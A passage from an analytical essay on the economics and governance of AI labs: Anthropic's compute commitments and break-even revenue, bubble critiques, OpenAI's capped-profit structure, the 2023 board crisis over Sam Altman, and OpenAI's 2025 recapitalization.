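By early November Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September, and almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the final prospectus gave a total of roughly $900 billion and a twelve-month figure of $70.7 billion.

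Earlier totals are lower. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives $518 billion, from a September draft, and Mowshowitz's $800 billion dates from October. The November total includes leases that had not started and contracts that Anthropic signed after September.

The total includes about $213.8 billion in arrangements that Anthropic can cancel or that depend on conditions not yet met. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion, not counted in the total, under contracts that set no fixed price. Some long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", which means Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computers.

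OpenAI doesn't have to publish a comparable schedule. One agreement alone, with the software and cloud company Oracle, was for $300 billion of compute.

Anthropic's share sale raised more than enough to pay for the first year. Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million new shares at $83 each, and the banks handling the sale later bought another 147 million. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, several of them its suppliers. The total was about $117.6 billion before fees, consistent with the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep. But as Zinner points out, Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of it in other forms, so about $105 billion was new to Anthropic's plans.

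### A break-even calculation

The revenue that would pay for these orders depends on how much falls due, over how many years, and how much of each dollar of sales is left to pay for compute. If C is the amount due, T the number of years and m the share of revenue left after every cost except compute, the yearly revenue needed is

R = C / (T × m)

From October 2026 to the end of 2030, C is $447.5 billion and T is 4.25 years. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts give a value for m. Its adjusted operating profit was $2.463 billion and its compute cost $9.863 billion, so $12.326 billion, or 73% of revenue, was available for compute. The result is

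R = 447.5 / (4.25 × 0.73) ≈ $144 billion a year

Third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion over a full year, so average sales would have to be a little more than double that. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic pays the full amount due by 2030, cancels nothing and buys no other compute.
- Its other costs stay at 27% of revenue. Staff shares and donation charges don't count, since they use little or no cash.
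- Payments come out of revenue alone, without savings, loans, interest or tax.
- Only the total by the end of 2030 matters, so a shortfall in one year can be made up in another.

Gross margin, the usual measure of a software company's profitability, would be wrong here because it already deducts the cost of the compute that serves customers, which the calculation would then count twice. The last column below starts from third-quarter revenue and applies the same percentage growth every quarter until the end of 2030.

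| Share of revenue left for compute | Average yearly revenue needed | Yearly growth that would supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $211 billion | 55% |
| 60% | $175 billion | 46% |
| 73% (third quarter of 2026) | $144 billion | 36% |
| 85% | $124 billion | 28% |

Growth of 36% a year looks modest for a company whose sales rose 47% in one quarter. It would bring revenue in 2028 to about $120 billion, compared with the projection of about $200 billion cited in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic would be about $122 billion short by the end of 2030 if sales grew by only 20% a year, and $237 billion short if they didn't grow at all. Its cash, short-term investments, credit and sale proceeds come to about $264 billion, which would cover even the larger shortfall, but it would then start 2031 with little money left and nearly $450 billion still to pay.

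The revenue needed depends as much on when payments fall due as on the margin. If the $895.4 billion were spread evenly over the period to 2045, covering it would require only $64 billion in revenue a year, slightly less than Anthropic already earns. Headlines tend to compare the full $900 billion with one year's sales, which overstates the burden. But if the extra $175 billion of unpriced compute all fell due before 2031, the required annual revenue would rise from $144 billion to $201 billion.

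All this only covers costs, and shareholders also expect a return. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A 10% return on that would require $140 billion a year in profit. With the same margin and compute, Anthropic would need revenue of about $336 billion a year, five times its third-quarter pace, and it could hardly serve that many customers without ordering more computers. Investors may be willing to wait for that return, but they were counting on it when they agreed to the price they paid.

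Only a rougher estimate is possible for OpenAI. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, so its revenue would have to more than double, with no increase in costs, for it to break even.

### How orders narrow later choices

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. About 79% of its revenue depends on usage, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future services, about 1.5% of what Anthropic had agreed to spend. To pay for its commitments, the company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Kahn reports that it now offers discounts to businesses that accept minimum payments over several years.

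A lab that orders compute cautiously ends up paying more for it or turning customers away. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, roughly half of its compute total, and this was the main reason its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. A lab can therefore end up with enormous commitments even if no investor or supplier demands them.

A pause becomes expensive once Anthropic has placed its compute orders, because it owes about $1.4 billion a week over the first year. If it held back a finished model for six months, about $35 billion in compute bills would come due. It could still use the computers to serve existing models or run safety research. It also has the cash to get through a delay, unlike Ada, the founder in the Heron example, who had to worry about next month's rent. The bigger problem is that Anthropic would have to grow faster afterwards.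 In the example above, one year without growth raises the growth needed in the remaining years from 36% to 59%.

The same pressure applies to smaller decisions. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion. Cutting them off costs more when the company has already ordered the compute to serve them. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once described as a last resort. By August the advertisements were on course to earn $1 billion a year, less than a tenth of OpenAI's adjusted loss for one quarter. Neither case proves that either company acted because of a contract, and companies without such commitments also seek advertising revenue.

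### The case that it is a bubble

Before most of these figures came out, several critics had concluded that the investment could not pay off. Their arguments overlap with Timcke's account of overaccumulation but rely more on prices and debt. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, from February 2026, makes the most sweeping case. It starts from the industry's own plans for revenue to rise steeply around 2028. It argues that only superintelligence could justify such a rise, and that language models cannot get there because they match statistical patterns without understanding them. It concludes that customers would never pay enough and the boom would collapse.

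The essay also argues that OpenAI's backers want the same payday as Uber's investors, who spent years promoting a loss-making company until they could sell their shares to the public. Anthropic's listing gives this theory only weak support so far. Existing shareholders sold 24 million of the 1,127 million shares in the public offering, about 2%, and the company received the proceeds from the rest. Early investors may still sell later.

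The economist Servaas Storm concentrates on costs in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research organisation critical of mainstream economics. Storm accepts that the cost of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) fell from $20 in late 2022 to $0.40 in August 2025. But a typical business query had grown from about 220 tokens to 22,000, because newer models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. On those numbers, the cost of a query roughly doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9 cents. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for a million tokens while OpenAI charged $7.50, and Storm expected competition to push prices down as costs went up.

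Chips account for almost three quarters of the investment in a data centre, according to *After AI*, published on New Left Review's blog, Sidecar, and they wear out or become outdated within a few years. Railways and fibre-optic cables, by contrast, outlasted the investment bubbles in which they were built. Lenders to data centres usually expect borrowers to refinance the whole loan after five to seven years, by which time the chips may be nearly worthless. *After AI* cites JP Morgan's estimate that AI companies would need about $650 billion in revenue every year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on planned spending.

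*After AI* does allow that AI companies could become profitable. They might keep prices low until customers have built AI into their work and cannot leave, then raise them. Storm predicts nearly the opposite, and so far that prediction has been more accurate. Many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever has the better model. When Anthropic began to sell a legal product, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI.

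### What the 2026 figures changed

The claim that customers would not pay has held up worst. An essay in American Affairs treated OpenAI's revenue as roughly all that anyone could earn from users of language models, and doubted that people who had paid $4 billion in 2024 would soon pay hundreds of billions. In the third quarter of 2026 the two labs together took in $27 billion, an annual rate of more than $100 billion, and Anthropic earned the larger share. Sceptics had estimated that 3% to 5% of ChatGPT users paid. OpenAI now has more than 100 million paying users, roughly one in ten. Tully reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) that the number of businesses spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 to 11,900 in a year. Customers were paying without superintelligence, for models that had improved far more than the essay had presented as possible.

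Storm's claim that there is "no world" in which the spending pays off was also too strong. At the end of 2025 Anthropic earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, which would have been impossible if costs always rose faster than sales. That fell to $1.72 in the third quarter.

Defenders of the boom can also point to revenue forecasts that proved too low, but forecasts of spending were too low by a wider margin. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Anthropic had told investors its annual revenue might reach $70 billion by 2028. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue passed that mark between July and October 2026, about two years early. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that the same investors were told cloud infrastructure would cost an estimated $80 billion through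 2029. Anthropic has since committed to spending more than five times as much by the end of 2030. Because these commitments have grown faster than sales, sales growth alone cannot settle whether the product earns back its cost.

Several of the older doubts therefore remain. Price competition led to cuts and discounts that took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Customers are also unsure what they are getting for their money. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and Altman called worry about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. The survey is hard to reconcile with the sales figures. Businesses may be buying ahead of results, in which case some will cut back, or the gains may go to a minority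 of heavy users. Anthropic's five largest customers supply a quarter of its revenue, so losing even a few of them would noticeably reduce it.

The argument about short-lived chips matters more for Anthropic than it used to. Until now the company has mostly rented its machines, and it spent only $482 million on its own equipment in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that it now plans to buy the chips for some data centres itself. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of such a centre's cost, and Anthropic will bear the loss if they become obsolete early.

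The critics were, if anything, too generous to OpenAI. American Affairs used OpenAI's mid-2025 forecasts, which projected that the company would spend about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in 2026. It actually spent about $2.50 in the second quarter and $2.09 in the third, excluding stock compensation for staff. The forecasts also had OpenAI funding $31 billion of losses through 2026, but its adjusted losses came to $21 billion in those two quarters alone. OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly but still doesn't cover its spending. In November 2026 the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027.

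## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in pledges in the first few years. The founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) gave two reasons for choosing a nonprofit: researchers with no obligation to produce a financial return could concentrate on doing good, and when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading lab that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. Its openness had a limit even then. The copy of the announcement posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", words missing from the version now on OpenAI's website.

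The founders also wanted a rival to Google, which had recently bought DeepMind. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes a dinner in July 2015 at which Altman, Musk and others worried that Google might monopolise artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have stayed a small charity if it had only wanted to do useful research, but keeping up with Google required spending on a similar scale.

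Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Musk puts his contribution at roughly $38 million, according to testimony reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

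### The argument over control

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that developers could now link hundreds of chips to run one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine allowed. A lab therefore needed 10 to 100 times as much computing hardware to compete as it had before. A month later Sutskever asked to expand from 600 chips to 5,000, for up to $12 million plus running costs, and estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

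These emails are in a selection OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. They show Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreeing in the summer of 2017 that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form, then falling out over who would run its replacement. Musk wanted more than half the equity, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

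Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but refused in an email on 20 September because the arrangement could leave one person in sole command of AGI. In the same email, they admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. OpenAI had no outside investors yet, so the expectation of shares alone had made two founders less careful about the mission.

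Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries in the meantime. OpenAI chose which emails to release, and they favour its side. In a court filing that OpenAI quotes in a later reply, Musk agrees that the founders discussed a for-profit arm, but says he insisted that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk had also wanted his control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

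In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would pay for the research. Brockman replied that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was its biggest tool. But he also reported that potential backers had told him there was some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Musk left the board that February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year.

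Whether OpenAI needed the billions depends on how one interprets its mission. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, agreed in testimony that commercial AI products required huge amounts of compute but said the mission did not necessarily require it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She is right if the mission was to make AI safer or to advise governments, but her claim is much harder to defend if OpenAI had to be one of the leading labs, as the founding announcement proposed.

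### How the cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. A general partner runs such a partnership, while limited partners contribute money and share in the profits but have no say in management. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. OpenAI (2019) explained in its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and that those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

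Money was to leave the company in this order:

1. The general partner decided whether to pay out any profit. It was free to put every dollar back into research.
2. When it did pay, each investor and employee received a share, until that person's total reached a ceiling fixed by contract. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.
3. Anything that would have gone to an investor above the ceiling went to the nonprofit.

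Take an investor who put in amount I for a share s of the profits, with a ceiling of k times the investment. If the company eventually pays out a total of V, then

investor's payment = the smaller of s × V and k × I

and the ceiling takes effect once V exceeds k × I / s.

Suppose the investor put in $10 million when the company was worth $1 billion, the valuation Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* gives for the first backers. That bought a 1% stake, with returns capped at $1 billion. The table assumes that no later investor dilutes the stake and that the company pays out its full value, through profits or a sale.

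| Value of the company | 1% of that value | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The company has to be worth more than $100 billion, 100 times its starting value, before this investor gives up anything. If new investors dilute the stake to 0.5%, the threshold rises to $200 billion.

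By 2023 the order of payment was more complicated. Kahn saw documents for Microsoft's $10 billion investment that January. Under their terms, OpenAI's first investors would recover their initial capital before anyone else was paid. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion, and after that 49% until it had made $92 billion. The other investors and the employees would take another 49%, up to about $150 billion. Fortune (2023), citing the news site Semafor, put the nonprofit's share at the remaining 2%. As each group reached its limit, its share would pass to the nonprofit.

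On those terms, once Microsoft had its $13 billion back, OpenAI would have to pay out another $188 billion before Microsoft's share lapsed. The nonprofit would keep full control of the company during that time but receive less than $4 billion of the $188 billion. Kahn (2023) calculated in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* that paying Microsoft off would take about a decade even if OpenAI made its first profit in 2024 and doubled it every year.

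### Was a ceiling of 100 times too high?

When OpenAI announced the cap, TechCrunch noted that a $10 million investment could return $1 billion before reaching it, and reported concern that OpenAI would end up like any other AI startup. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, was more worried that nothing would stop OpenAI, which had already changed its form once, from raising the cap from 100 times an investment to 1,000 times.

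OpenAI's defence was that its first investors were taking an extreme risk. It expected a successful AGI company to create far more value than it would owe them, and planned to offer later investors lower caps on their returns. Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). In a talk transcribed by the Stanford Technology Ventures Program (2024), an OpenAI speaker argued that donors are much harder to persuade than investors because they never get their money back.

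OpenAI's growth made a cap of 100 times less absurd than it had looked. In November 2023, when OpenAI was planning a share sale at about $86 billion, a first-round stake was worth 86 times its cost, ignoring dilution. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the investor in the example would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have been owed $7.5 billion, had the cap still existed. Dilution would reduce the nonprofit's amount, but the first investors' gains were large enough for the cap to matter.

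Irpan asked the better question. The profit cap became stricter at first. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites Altman's 2021 statement that new investors' returns were capped at a single-digit multiple. Microsoft's cap of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, about seven times, is consistent with that. But in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not announced. Evidence at the 2026 trial supports the reports, at least for Microsoft. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from the company's president, Brad Smith, with a footnote on the 20% increase.

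Four annual increases of 20% would lift Microsoft's ceiling from $92 billion to about $191 billion. An investment that grows more slowly than that falls further below the ceiling every year, so the cap would limit only exceptional returns that arrived quickly. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 reorganisation, while it was still losing money. Musk had testified that capped investments were compatible with the charity. When asked in court whether any cap would do, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune (2026).

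Whatever its level, the cap did little to restrain investors whose returns were far below it. Like uncapped investors, they wanted more revenue, sooner. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license its technology to raise money but would refuse any licence that conflicted with the mission. Former employees later told Kahn that Microsoft's first investment, also in 2019, had pushed OpenAI towards commercial products, and towards language models at the expense of other research. Language models proved very successful, so the push may not have harmed the research, but it came long before any investor was close to the cap.

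### Five days in November 2023

The cap limited investors' profits, and the nonprofit's board was supposed to oversee everything else. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) trace the board's authority through the general partner to the company in which Microsoft held its stake, and conclude that the board controlled every entity in the chain. Investors had accepted contracts in which OpenAI advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Fortune (2023) saw investment materials from that year and found no sign of a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a particular executive leaves.

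On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with directors and that this had hindered their work, but it gave no example. Brockman, who had not attended the meeting, resigned that day. Fan and Nguyen report that the only manager who knew beforehand was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive.

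By Saturday the board was negotiating Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported that much of the pressure to reinstate him came from Microsoft, with support from other investors and staff. The talks failed, and on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab at Microsoft. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised each of them a job.

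Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Employees had expected to sell some of their shares to investors at the $86 billion valuation, and The Information reported the day after the dismissal that the sale was in jeopardy. A job at Microsoft would replace an employee's salary, but it would not by itself make up for the value the shares would lose if the staff left OpenAI.

The two sides announced a deal late on 21 November, and by the 22nd Altman and Brockman had their jobs back, but not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

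### The outside review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because their relationship and trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the old board had moved too quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

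OpenAI released only a summary of the review, and the lawyers' client was the board that had replaced the one under review. Still, the central finding agrees with what the dismissed directors said. Toner wrote within two weeks of the dismissal that the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied wanting to slow its work. This makes the popular story of cautious directors stopping a reckless product unlikely. Safety was still relevant, because a board of outsiders learns about risks mainly from the chief executive, and if it cannot trust what he reports, it cannot judge whether the products are safe.

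Several of the participants testified under oath in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. The jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. But the testimony supplied much of what the board had left out in 2023. Toner said that Sutskever had started the process by bringing her serious concerns about Altman, and that the decision resulted from a pattern involving "honesty and candor" rather than any single act. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, also report that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. An email from 19 November 2023 supports part of her account. In it, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026).

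Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had signed the letter demanding his return, so signing it did not prove confidence in Altman. Campbell had signed too. She said she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a courtroom report reposted by Sarkari Forms.

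According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. If he was right, the nonprofit's directors were supposed to oversee a major technology company without any full-time staff of their own.

### Who overruled the board?

Many observers concluded that financial interests had prevailed over the charity. Meyer (2023) summed up the result in the title *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Kahn had argued over that weekend that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft by relying on it for most of its money and all of its cloud computing, although no governance document gave Microsoft that control. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that Microsoft would have kept its stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed, so OpenAI had more to lose from a break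 than Microsoft did.

The trial added stronger evidence. In the days after the dismissal, Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella about possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He said the board could have ignored him, which was legally true. But a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed was discussing with OpenAI's largest investor who should supervise him.

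Microsoft's power still had limits. It did not prevent the dismissal, and two days of pressure from investors failed to reverse it. The directors responded by hiring Shear. They reversed their decision only after almost all the staff had threatened to leave, which suggests that the employees' threat was decisive.

Aprill and colleagues suspect that the employees' equity explains their choice, and write that the protest would have meant more if they had not stood to profit from the company's valuation. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody knows how many would have signed without shares. Campbell's reason was close to the opposite of greed, and others may have liked Altman, feared for their jobs or followed their colleagues. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

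Equity mattered, even if it was only one of several motives. OpenAI had created the capped-profit company partly to offer staff what its announcement called "startup-like equity", because the charity was losing researchers to better-paying rivals. This gave almost everyone who built the models a reason to care about the share price. The structure kept investors off the board, and its safeguards stopped directors with financial stakes from voting on matters that posed a conflict of interest. No such rule could apply to employees, who had no formal vote but whose cooperation the board needed every day.

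The remaining explanation is that the board had enough power and used it badly. Its critics have a strong case. The directors accused Altman of lacking candour without publishing any evidence, surprised the staff and their largest investor, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. In their letter, employees called the directors incompetent. A warning would have given Altman time to organise the same resistance earlier, which explains the secrecy but not why the directors had no convincing account ready once the news was out. Several senior people shared the directors' doubts about Altman, and the board might have kept some of them on its side if it had gathered their evidence first.

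Better preparation by the board would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's offer of jobs, but fewer employees might have signed the letter, perhaps few enough for OpenAI to survive their departure. The board's mistakes therefore probably made a difference, but a charity has weak control if it can overrule its investors only by making no mistakes. The employees' threat to leave was also credible largely because Microsoft could afford to hire 700 people at once. Investors seem to have prevailed through that threat, and the board's mistakes helped them considerably.

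Vertesi and colleagues' theory that dependence on large investors makes all boards decide alike fits Altman's return better than his dismissal. A board elected by shareholders would have been very unlikely to dismiss a popular chief executive just before an $86 billion share sale. OpenAI's legal structure allowed its board to make a decision that investors opposed, although that decision lasted only five days.

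There were few ways to challenge the settlement on the charity's behalf. Aprill and colleagues thought that the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, could act, and perhaps California's could too, but that Delaware seldom interferes with nonprofits. The departed directors might have been able to sue those who remained, though Aprill and colleagues doubted they would be willing to.

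## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, did not intervene until eleven months after Altman's return. On 9 October 2024 she opened a review because of news reports that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating and had asked OpenAI how it would move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

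### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it again needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have become one shareholder among many, with a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) estimates that this stake would be 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

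In April 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general an open letter opposing the plan. Its leaders include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. The group objected that the nonprofit would lose control of the business and that the attorneys general would also lose their oversight. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, also pressed California to act, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by Bracy (2026) and another coalition member. Musk was already suing OpenAI. *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*, a Vox article, also lists Nobel laureates, effective altruists and competing companies among the opponents. The opponents had different interests, and a competitor would have gained from any delay, but most argued that a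 duty to investors would conflict with the mission.

OpenAI gave way on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Ten days after the announcement, in a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) still maintained that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

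Management may have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The report appeared two months before the open letter, so the campaigners probably deserve less credit for the idea than the outcome suggests. However, the attorneys general had been at work since 2024, and they obtained much more from OpenAI than a defence against Musk.

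### The settlement of October 2025

Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings said in a statement the next day that she did not object. OpenAI then completed what it called a recapitalization, exchanging the old capped claims for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
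| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit, through the general partner | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who chooses the company's board | No separate board with final authority | Shareholders | The Foundation |
| Who has the last word on safety | The nonprofit | The company | A committee of the Foundation |
| The charity's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion | About 26%, plus a warrant |
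| What the attorneys general oversee | The nonprofit and, through it, the business | The nonprofit's charitable work | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these conditions, most of which Delaware also obtained:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
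- The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must serve on that board alone.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of management.
- The company must supply the Foundation with the research, models and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
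- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year.
- The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker powers for itself or a move out of California.

The rule about safety decisions goes well beyond the balancing duty in ordinary PBC law. Not For Private Gain called the rule a foundational requirement, but also called it unfortunate that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

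Several other conditions depend on OpenAI to police itself. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, and the company's own compliance officer helps give it. Bonta's 21 days' notice gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a change he opposed.

OpenAI also agreed to publish its charter as the principles the company would follow. The charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Jennings's office considered this a key concession, but as Not For Private Gain points out, the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. OpenAI's new agreement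 with Microsoft no longer excludes AGI from the technology Microsoft can use.

### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. Class N stock lets its holder appoint and remove the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares. New investors can therefore reduce the Foundation's share of the profits without reducing its control, and Bracy notes that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

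Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months and cannot choose the replacements. If every common share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal needs about 90% of the remaining shares. That threshold would fall to 83% if the Foundation's stake shrank to 20%, and to 67% if it sold everything. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could use this power against the directors most devoted to the mission. Such a vote would be hard to win now, but it becomes easier as the Foundation sells shares to pay for grants.

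The Foundation's most direct power over what OpenAI releases is through the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the two organisations gives the committee what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right". The extent of the committee's authority depends partly on a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote.

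According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group at the company ordinarily assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of part-time directors has to learn about a problem and understand it before it can overrule that decision, so Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to hire full-time staff and outside experts for the committee.

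### Did the charity get a fair price?

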